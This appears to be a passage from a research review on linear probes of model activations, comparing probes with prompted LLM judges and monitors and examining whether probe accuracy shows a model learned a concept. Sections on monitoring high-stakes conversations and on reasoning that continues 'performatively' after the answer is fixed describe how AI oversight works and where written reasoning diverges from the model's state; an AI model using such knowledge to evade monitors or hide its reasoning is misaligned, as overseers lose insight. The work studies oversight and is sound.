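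The last argument is weak, because a system can write fluently and still get facts wrong, and a probe could learn a different average for each criterion. The surface test is also inconclusive, since activations can reflect a writing style in far more detail than 13 statistics can. A test on summaries from systems not in the training data would be more convincing.

The selected features didn't explain what the probes had learned. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of such features, has descriptions for 113 of the 140 distinct features the team selected in Gemma. A small language model wrote each description from the texts that most activate the feature. The largest groups concerned numbers (36 features) and computer code or markup (21). A keyword search for terms related to the four criteria matched 13% of the entries, and most of those matches were accidental, such as "code structure delimiters"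 for "structure".

Feature descriptions about numbers make sense at this position because the judge is about to output a number. A few explicitly mentioned rating scales. As Haldar's team point out, the descriptions come from general web text, so a feature that responds to numbers there may have a different role when the model rates a summary. Still, the descriptions contain almost nothing about summaries, so they do little to explain why a summary got a low score.

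### Does the probe reveal what the model "really thinks"?

The results could occur even if the judges never formed the right assessment. Suppose a judge's activation has two entries, the number of grammatical errors e and the number of formatting faults f. The judge follows its rubric and outputs 5 − e − f. The experts ignore formatting, so their rating is 5 − e.

For a summary with no grammatical errors (e = 0) and two formatting faults (f = 2), the judge model outputs 3 and the experts give 5. A probe trained on expert ratings learns a weight of −1 for e and 0 for f, so it also gives 5. The activation contains the information needed to compute the expert rating, but only the probe combines it as the experts do. The probe therefore matches the experts better than the judge's output does, even though the model contains no hidden rating of 5.

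A trained classifier can beat a prompted model even without access to that model's activations. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on 2,000 human comparisons for each type of political text. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.89 for survey answers and 0.73 for congressional statements, compared with 0.87 and 0.66 for the best prompted models. For advertisements, it did slightly worse than the best prompted model, at 0.89 compared with 0.92. DeBERTa learned the annotators' standard from examples and had no access to the larger models, so its success could not have come from information in those models that was missing from their answers.

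Human labels aren't always better than the model's answers, either. Licht and colleagues took pairs of survey answers that a model and the original human scores ranked in clearly opposite orders, and asked four new annotators to compare them. In most cases, the annotators agreed with the model. A probe trained on the original labels would have learned some of their errors.

The summary study supports the narrower claim that the judge's activations contain information that predicts expert ratings but is missing from its output. Haldar's team describe their evidence as correlational and say it doesn't show whether a judge uses the selected features to produce its rating. They recommend using such probes to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score.

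### Preferences and confidence

Other comparisons show that a probe's advantage depends on what it was trained to predict. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) first examined ordinary prompted ratings from 12 judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. When they sampled ten ratings for the same response, the most stable judges gave their most frequent rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40% to 50% of the time. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, with some judges averaging 7 to 8 out of 10 even for responses that the dataset marked as the worse of two.

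The team then trained probes to distinguish preferred from rejected responses and tested them on two kinds of benchmark. The first measured how often a method scored the better of two responses higher. The second measured how well its scores correlated with ratings of single responses by people or GPT-4.

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly: written rating | Pairs ranked correctly: expected rating | Pairs ranked correctly: probe | Correlation: written rating | Correlation: expected rating | Correlation: probe |
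|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | failed | 73% | 0.36 | failed | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Prometheus had no usable expected rating because it did not follow the instruction to output only a number, but a probe could still read its activations. For Phi-4, the expected rating did as well as the probe at comparing pairs and much better at rating single responses. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the training objective pushed the probes' scores towards the extremes. A probe trained to separate good responses from bad ones can rank a pair correctly but still rate both responses inaccurately on a five-point scale.

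The team also trained probes without human or GPT-4 preferences, using responses from stronger language models as positive examples and responses from weaker models as negative ones. These probes ranked pairs almost as accurately as the others (79% versus 80% for Phi-4). A user could not tell from the accuracy alone whether "quality" meant GPT-4's preferences or the style of a stronger model.

A probe can also predict whether an LLM judge's verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had judges write out their reasoning, state their confidence and pick the better of two responses. They trained a linear probe on the last activation, labelled 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They minimised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label.

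Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. If a judge is right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, the error for that group of cases is 0.20. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors across all groups, weighted by group size. For Llama 70B on test questions of the same kind as the training data, it was 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.025 for the probe. On JudgeBench, a benchmark absent from training, it was 0.145 for stated confidence and 0.077 for the probe.

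On RewardBench, where the judges are more often right, stated confidence did better than the probes, with an error of 0.045 against 0.067 for Llama 70B and 0.038 against 0.145 for Llama 8B. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges tend to be overconfident, which does little harm when most verdicts are correct, while the probes' estimates are conservative. The probes had also learned the rate of wrong verdicts in their training data, which may have been too high for an easier benchmark. They also had help from the judges' stated confidence, because each judge gave it before the probe read its activation.

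### Monitoring conversations

For monitoring, the comparison also has to take compute into account. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes conversations, and tested them on six datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Their best probes use a weighted combination of all tokens' activations. For the prompted monitors, they gave a model the conversation and compared the probabilities of two continuations, one calling it high-stakes and the other low-stakes.

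The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of prompted models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best monitor that used a whole language model caught 55%. But the probes needed about a millionth of the computation because they reused activations.

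Adding 32 labelled examples similar to the test data noticeably improved the probes, and with more of them the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes were trained on examples of GPT-4o's standard, while the prompted models had to apply a description of it. In a 2025 study by Tillman and Mossing, some probes beat prompting without such extra examples. McKenzie's team attribute the difference between the two studies' results to Tillman and Mossing using training data closer to their test data and putting less effort into the competing prompts.

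Handwritten test cases revealed gaps in the labels' definition of "high-stakes". The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the team deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss requests for "responsible money laundering". A prompted model can make such mistakes too, but a user who notices one can add a sentence to the prompt, while correcting a probe requires finding new examples and retraining it.

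The two methods seem to make different errors. McKenzie's team took the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, had a language model score them too, and averaged the two scores. For all but the strongest monitor, this worked better than either method alone. The system that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini also passed only uncertain cases to a language model.

### Forced answers during reasoning

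In the comparisons so far, the labels or the judgments of which verdicts were correct came from outside the model. A probe can also learn to predict the model's own final answer, which removes the advantage of learning an outside standard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

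The team compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first was a probe on the activations up to that point. The second was a forced answer, where they cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and either named the answer the reasoning suggested or replied that it did not yet suggest one.

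Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token in a long text reliably carries the answer. Attention probes worked, but they are not linear because they learn how much weight to give each token.

On the general-knowledge questions, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved together, though for GPT-OSS the monitor improved at a noticeably different rate from the probe. The monitor may have done worse partly because it was allowed to give no answer, unlike the forced model.

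The team call the early reasoning on easy questions performative, because the model goes on writing about different options after its answer has become predictable. Some cases looked different, such as a question about the programming language Python, where the probe first predicted the answer for version 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned version 3.

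The probe was well ahead of someone reading the unfinished reasoning, but on easy questions, forcing the same model to answer also revealed its answer early, so the information missing from the reasoning text was available without access to the activations. The probe's practical advantage is that it can run at every token without interrupting the model. When the team stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on the general-knowledge questions and saved 68% of the tokens.

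### The two methods side by side

| | Prompted rating | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | In the prompt, in words | In the labels of the training texts |
| Reasons for the score | Available on request, but possibly not the real ones | None |
| Repeating the calculation | Requires running the whole model | Requires one weighted sum, once the activation is known |
| Labelled examples | Optional | Necessary |
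| What can move the score | Wording, rating scale, sampling | Training texts, labels, layer, and any prompt around the text |
| Errors in these studies | Bunched ratings, or the right order on the wrong part of the scale | Reactions to single words, or too much caution on easier material |
| Correcting an error | Edit the prompt | Find new examples and retrain |
| Extra cost per text if the model is already running | Another run of a language model | Almost none |

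## Does an accurate probe show that the model has learned the concept?

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but the model may not have learned that information during training. The words of a text are often enough to predict the label, and even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in them. A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise examples. Researchers therefore have to measure the same kind of probe's accuracy on random labels or on an untrained network before they attribute a probe's accuracy to the model's training.

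### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

Suppose someone labels each corner of a square positive or negative at random. A straight line can separate the two classes in 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It fails only when opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners don't.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count. For p points and a linear classifier with N adjustable weights, the number of labellings it can fit perfectly is

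C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

A probe with a bias has N = d + 1. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. Randomly scattered points almost always meet this condition.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula for C(p, N), the number of ways a linear boundary with N adjustable weights can label p points, by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that gives a particular labelling of the existing points can also pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through the new point leaves one fewer adjustable weight, so C(p, N−1) of the labellings double, and C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

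It follows that a linear probe can fit every labelling of d + 1 points and exactly half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points. Llama 3.1 8B has activations with 4,096 entries, which gives these figures:

| Training examples | Labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

In a space of this size, perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples is not evidence that the labels are related to the activations. The probes for summary quality in the previous section had fewer training examples than weights, so without a penalty they could have fitted any set of ratings.

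A held-out test exposes this kind of memorisation, because a probe fitted to random labels does no better than chance on new examples. Cover also calculated how often a new point's class is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit the training data put it on one side and some on the other. For random labels and d = 4,096, about 98% of new points are ambiguous after 8,194 training examples, and a third still are after 16,384. Real classifiers have two advantages that the calculation leaves out, since examples of one category tend to lie together and many training methods place the boundary in the middle of the gap between categories.

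Theory gives little help in choosing a safe number of examples. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that with 4,096 dimensions, about 40,000 examples guarantee an accuracy within five percentage points of the best linear probe's. But the paper counts the possible probes by multiplying the number of weights by the 2³² values each can take, when it should raise 2³² to the power of the number of weights. With that correction, the formula gives about 73 million examples. Guarantees that must hold for every possible dataset are too loose to help, so researchers rely on held-out tests.

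Good held-out accuracy means that the probe has found a real regularity. But the probe may have memorised words that recur in the test set, or it may be using information that was already plain in the input.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe has memorised a tag for each word. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't rule out memorisation, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

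Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to prefer linear probes, or at least small ones. Still, the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so linearity doesn't prevent memorisation.

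Comparing layers by selectivity can also give a different result from comparing them by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe relies on it more there.

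*Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity reflects both.

A probe that follows a correlated property instead of the concept can also have high selectivity, because real labels usually have correlates and random labels don't. Barez and colleagues, who still present control tasks as a standard check in 2026, therefore go too far when they read high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

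Probes that classify whole texts or reasoning steps need different controls, and recent studies have designed these to test for the shortcut a probe seems likely to use. Mehrafarin and Konstas, whose probes predict whether a model can already answer correctly partway through its reasoning, worried that a probe might only detect how far the reasoning had progressed. For their controls, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions were labeled as successes. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains only a small part of their performance.

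*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. As a control, it moves each sequence's full set of labels to another sequence. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires probes for one set of moral judgements to beat a classifier that uses only weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points.

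A difference-of-means direction computed on one dataset and tested on another can't memorise the test set, but it can still score well by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels. The results of these two controls differed more in spread than in average, so the study divides a direction's advantage over each control by the spread of that control's results.

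### How much effort does the probe need?

Two probes can be equally accurate even though one learned a simple rule and the other memorised thousands of cases. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the difference as the length of a message.

Suppose a sender knows all the labels and a receiver has only the activations. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits at p = 0.95. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next portion, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. If the probe can learn the rule from a few examples, nearly all the later labels take few bits. A probe that has to memorise each word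 separately needs many bits per label for much longer.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the same control task, using a neural network with two hidden layers.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Message length, real tags | Message length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before the first layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
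| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, so selectivity was negative. Encoding the real tags still took a much shorter message. Adding the first layer's context nearly halved the message for the real tags and lengthened the message for the random tags.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the idea behind control tasks. If probing measures how much information activations contain about a label, there is no difference between a probe that reads out the label and one that "just learned the task", and the most accurate probe is always the best one. But almost no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, so in principle the activations determine the sentence and therefore contain the same information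 about the label as the sentence does. A network can make some of the information in its input easier to extract, but it can't add any.

Pimentel and colleagues then measured how much more information a probe could extract from the activations of BERT, another 2018 language model, than from a fixed vector for each word. BERT did better for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better for grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most 12%. If the sentence already contains the answer, a claim about what the model has learned has to be about how easily the answer can be extracted, and one way to define "easily" is that a linear probe can read it.

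### Untrained networks as a baseline

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a probe's accuracy on it shows how much the input and architecture provide by themselves. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output labeled 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer. The word vectors were trained, so the 0.9-point difference reflects only what ELMo had learned about context. Zhang and Bowman had found a similarly small gap in 2018, which widened when they gave the probes fewer training examples.

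*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar experiment with a fully randomised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on the averaged activations did better than chance at predicting whether a sentence was positive, probably because a random network still gives "awful" and "great" different vectors, which a probe can learn to tell apart.

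*The Dead Salmons* proposes a statistical test as a remedy. Researchers randomise the network many times, train a probe on each random copy, and check how often its accuracy matches that of a probe on the trained network. Suppose the probe on the trained network is 90% accurate on a balanced two-way task, and the probes on 99 random copies are between 80% and 84% accurate. The result is significant at the 1% level, but training the network accounts for only 6 to 10 of the 40 percentage points above chance. According to the paper, such tests eliminated some false discoveries in standard probing analyses and made other effects much smaller.

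Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to measure what it adds to the probe's accuracy, or probe a partly trained version of the model to see when in training the gain appears.

A trained network may have learned a concept even if a probe is no more accurate on it than on an untrained network. For example, a probe can easily detect whether a text contains the word "bomb" using almost any network's activations. This is true even if the network has learned to respond to the word, so the probe's accuracy can't be used to tell what the network learned in training.

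### Why random features can be enough

A theorem from the study of random features explains why untrained networks do so well. A random feature is a function of the input whose parameters are drawn at random and then fixed, such as cos(ω·x + v) with random ω and v. If some weighted average over all such features equals the quantity of interest, such as an object's position in an image, then a random sample of d features can approximate that average, much as an opinion poll approximates the opinions of a population.

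Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use this argument to show that for k quantities, some linear probe on d random features has an expected squared error of at most

kK²R²/d.

Here K is the largest value a feature can take. R limits the size of the weights in the average, so R is larger for more complicated quantities. Doubling the number of features halves the bound. With enough random features, a linear probe can therefore read out almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input.

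Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what people often infer from a successful probe, namely that the concept is one of the main axes along which the network organises its inputs. They call the strict version of that idea a linear world model. A network f has a linear world model of certain factors if

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z(x) contains the factors, rescaled to have variance 1 and no correlation with one another, W is a fixed matrix and μ a constant vector. The remainder ε is uncorrelated with the factors, and its variance is at most σ² times that of W z. If σ² is small, the factors account for nearly all the variation in the activations. Readability requires much less, since the factors can occupy a few directions among thousands.

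They propose three diagnostics for telling these situations apart.

- Reverse predictivity turns the probe round and predicts the activations from the factors. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the factors explains, while forward R² is the share of the factors' variance that the probe explains.
- Spectral concentration looks at the directions in which the activations vary most, taking as many of them as there are independent factors. It measures how much of the variance along each one is linear in the factors and averages the results.
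- Transfer trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

For example, suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and two of them are the factors. A probe can predict both factors perfectly from the activation, so forward R² is 1, but the factors account for only 2% of the activation's variance, so reverse R² is 0.02.

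### A simulation with known factors

To test the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues built neural networks whose inputs depended on just two factors, the coordinates of a point in a square. Each input consisted of 256 random cosine features of the point. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two coordinates, with or without a penalty on large weights.

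On the random networks, forward R² rose with width and came close to 1 at a width of about 100, while reverse R² levelled off near 0.2.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² on points outside the training region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a weight penalty | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without a penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

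All three networks look equally good by forward R². But the penalty discourages the large output weights needed to read a factor from a low-variance direction, so two networks that had both learned the task perfectly differed in how much of their variance the factors accounted for.

Spectral concentration and performance outside the training region distinguished the random network less clearly at this width than at smaller ones. Reverse R² also has a ceiling, because two factors can explain at most the variance along the two leading directions. In the random network, that was about 25% of the total, so a reverse R² of 0.2 was already about four fifths of the maximum. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting reverse R² as a share of this ceiling when comparing models, but in their own simulation that would hide most of the difference.

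### Results for vision models

The team then generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, using their 12 position coordinates as the factors. They rendered each layout twice, once underwater and once in the American West. They compared several trained image models with untrained copies and, as a further control, ran the same analysis on the images' raw pixels at low resolution. The models included DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and ResNet-50, an older type of network.

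| Input to the probe | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3-B, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, trained | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| CLIP, untrained | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
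| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | Not reported |

A linear probe located the people and animals better from the raw pixels than from any of the trained models, so its accuracy on those models can't show that they learned where objects are. The probe also did slightly better on the untrained ResNet-50 than on the trained one within a style, and much better across styles.

The diagnostics support a stronger claim for DINOv3. Training increased reverse R² about eightfold but forward R² by only about 40%, and the probe's directions transferred much better to the other style. Kutluozen and colleagues place such models between a random feature map and a linear world model. But raw pixels reached a larger share of their reverse R² ceiling than trained DINOv3 did, so a moderate reverse predictivity score doesn't require learning either.

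The untrained baseline depends on how the probe is fitted. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, untrained DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.33. Its activations vary much less than the trained model's, so the same penalty restricts the probe more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled R² to 0.66. A researcher who tunes the probe for the trained network and reuses those settings for the untrained one will overestimate what training contributed.

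On simpler images, the untrained model could do better than the trained one. For single coloured shapes in an otherwise empty room, trained and untrained DINOv3 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained model and 0.67 for the untrained one. Such pictures differ mostly in position, size and colour, and a random network's representations stay close to its input. On photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, the trained model was ahead again, reaching 28% of its ceiling compared with 7% for the untrained model.

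Larger models did not come closer to a linear world model. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, forward R² on the cartoon scenes rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Objects could be located more accurately from the larger models' representations, but they accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those representations. All these results concern images, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

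### Random concepts in bottleneck models

Some classifiers, such as post-hoc concept bottleneck models, predict an image's class from concept scores alone. They compute these scores by projecting a trained image network's activation onto directions with names such as "yellow belly" or "striped". Developers have cited accurate class predictions as support for the concepts.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of random directions increased. Models with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

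The final classifier can succeed because enough random projections preserve the activation. Suppose an activation h has two entries, and the random directions are (1, 2) and (3, −1). If the scores are 5 and 1, then h₁ + 2h₂ = 5 and 3h₁ − h₂ = 1, and the only solution is h = (1, 2). A classifier that can recover the activation this way can work even if the concepts' names are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that m random projections are enough for exact recovery when the activations lie in an m-dimensional space, even if m is much smaller than the number of entries.

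They also tested learned concepts on artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures. In one test, the concept probes were trained on images that looked different from those the bottleneck model had to classify. The probes were 98% accurate on images like their training images but only 77% accurate on the model's images. The final classifier still identified the 36 classes perfectly. When the team replaced it with a fixed rule that combined the concepts according to their names, accuracy fell to 21%.

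The random directions matched learned ones at predicting classes, but a random direction called "striped" would normally do badly at predicting which images have stripes. The result therefore applies when someone validates a set of concept scores by how well a second classifier trained on them performs. It doesn't discredit probes that pass a held-out test for their own concept.

### Can a concept with little variance still be represented?

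Defenders of probes can argue that requiring a concept to be a main axis of variation is too strict. A general-purpose model represents thousands of features, and if 1,000 independent features contributed equally to the variance, each would account for only 0.1% of it. Kutluozen and colleagues accept much of this argument. They don't expect pretrained models to be linear world models, and they acknowledge that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration undervalue concepts on rare, low-variance or overlapping directions. Both measures also give low scores to a concept that the network represents faithfully along a curve.

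A concept's share of the variance also depends on the test data. Suppose a concept shifts the activation by a fixed vector of length L whenever it is present. If a proportion p of texts contains the concept, the shift contributes p(1−p)L² to the variance. This is 0.25L² when half the texts contain the concept and about 0.01L² when 1% do. For the same network, reverse R² for a cyberattack concept could therefore be up to 25 times lower on ordinary traffic than on a balanced test set.

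Like a probe, the network's later layers can give a large weight to a direction along which the activations hardly vary. The network may therefore use a concept that accounts for only a small share of the variance, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

The reply shows that a low reverse R² does not mean the concept is absent. But an accurate probe still does not show that the model learned the concept, because both factors were also perfectly readable from the random networks in the simulation. For a low-variance concept, evidence of learning has to come from a probe that clearly outperforms untrained copies and simple input baselines, or that transfers to new conditions. Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer tests better suited to such concepts than the two variance measures. In their cartoon scenes, training raised the correlation across styles from 0.10 to 0.46 for DINOv3,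 but only from 0.31 to 0.34 for CLIP.

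## Does the score follow the concept or something that goes with it?

A probe can rank every test example correctly and still respond to a different attribute from the one it is named for. In restaurant reviews, for example, complaints about service and food often occur together, so a probe trained to detect the first may also react to the second. Comparing it with a probe trained on an untrained network doesn't show which attribute it responds to, because the trained model may have learned to represent both. To find out, researchers have to vary one attribute while keeping the other the same.

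### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem earlier, when testing for attributes that can't be observed directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the term construct validity. The construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, and the test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its scores as measures of that attribute.

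Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished convergent evidence, which shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, from discriminant evidence, which shows that the score doesn't also measure a different construct. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression test, which should not pick up anxiety instead. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the test's scores may well correlate with anxiety, but among equally depressed people, the more anxious ones shouldn't score higher.

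*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied construct validity to computer systems. As *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarizes their framework, the discriminant question is what else a measurement captures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) applies this question to linear probes, which may also capture a nuisance attribute, distinct from the target concept but possibly correlated with it.

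### Two scores with a perfect AUROC

Let T be 1 if a review complains about the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if it complains about the food. Klein compares the score s₁ = T with the score s₂ = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the scores are as follows.

| T (service) | N (food) | s₁ = T | s₂ = T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
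| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Under s₂, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative one at most 0.6. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.8 on either score classifies every review correctly. Adding a complaint about the food without changing the rest of the review leaves s₁ the same but raises s₂ by 0.6.

Real scores also contain noise. The smallest gap between a positive and a negative review is 1 under s₁ but only 0.4 under s₂, so noise too small to cause errors under s₁ can cause them under s₂. Most of these errors occur in reviews that complain about only one of the two things. If such reviews are rare in the test set, the AUROC hardly falls.

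### Why training gives the nuisance a weight

A training procedure will use a nuisance attribute if that improves its predictions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it may do so even when this doesn't improve accuracy. They assumed the best possible conditions, in which some entries of the activation depend only on the concept and are enough to classify every training example, while the other entries depend only on the nuisance. They also assumed that training maximises the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

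Four training examples are enough to show the effect.

| Label | Concept entry | Nuisance entry |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 3 | −1 |
| Negative | −1 | −1 |
| Negative | −3 | 1 |

The weights (1, 0) use only the concept and classify all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. The weights (1, 1) also classify them all correctly, with a margin of 1.41. The training method therefore selects (1, 1), which gives the nuisance as much weight as the concept. A new positive example with entries (1, −1) would fall exactly on the boundary.

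Across all four examples, the nuisance entry is uncorrelated with the label. It matches the label only for the two examples nearest to the first boundary, which is enough for the proof. Making the nuisance equally common in both classes therefore doesn't always keep it out of the weights.

Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same maximum-margin solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes. The result doesn't show how large the nuisance weight will be in an ordinary probe with a penalty. Kumar and colleagues were mainly concerned with methods that use a probe to remove a concept from a network, but they also proposed a way to measure a classifier's reliance on the nuisance:

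ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is a probe's accuracy on examples that break the usual link between the concept and the nuisance. A* is the accuracy, on the same examples, of a second probe trained on data in which the nuisance never varies. If the first probe gets 60% of these examples right and the second gets 90%, ψ is 0.33.

### Editing only the nuisance

Klein measured this reliance more directly by editing texts and seeing how far the score moved. The study used two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance.

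| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | A person rewrites what the review says about the food |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swaps the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" |

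For each pair and model, Klein fitted 70 kinds of linear probe to activations averaged over all tokens in a text. They covered seven layers and three methods: difference of means, logistic regression with five penalty strengths, and four versions of partial least squares, which moves in steps from the difference of means towards a least-squares probe. Klein sampled the 2,000 training texts so that the nuisance matched the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of them.

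The nuisance sensitivity of a probe is

CF_N = (average change in score when an edit flips only N) / (average gap in score between the two target classes).

This measure is positive if the score moves in the direction the training correlation predicts. It is 0 if there is no net shift, and 1 if changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class does. For the score s₂ above, it is 0.6.

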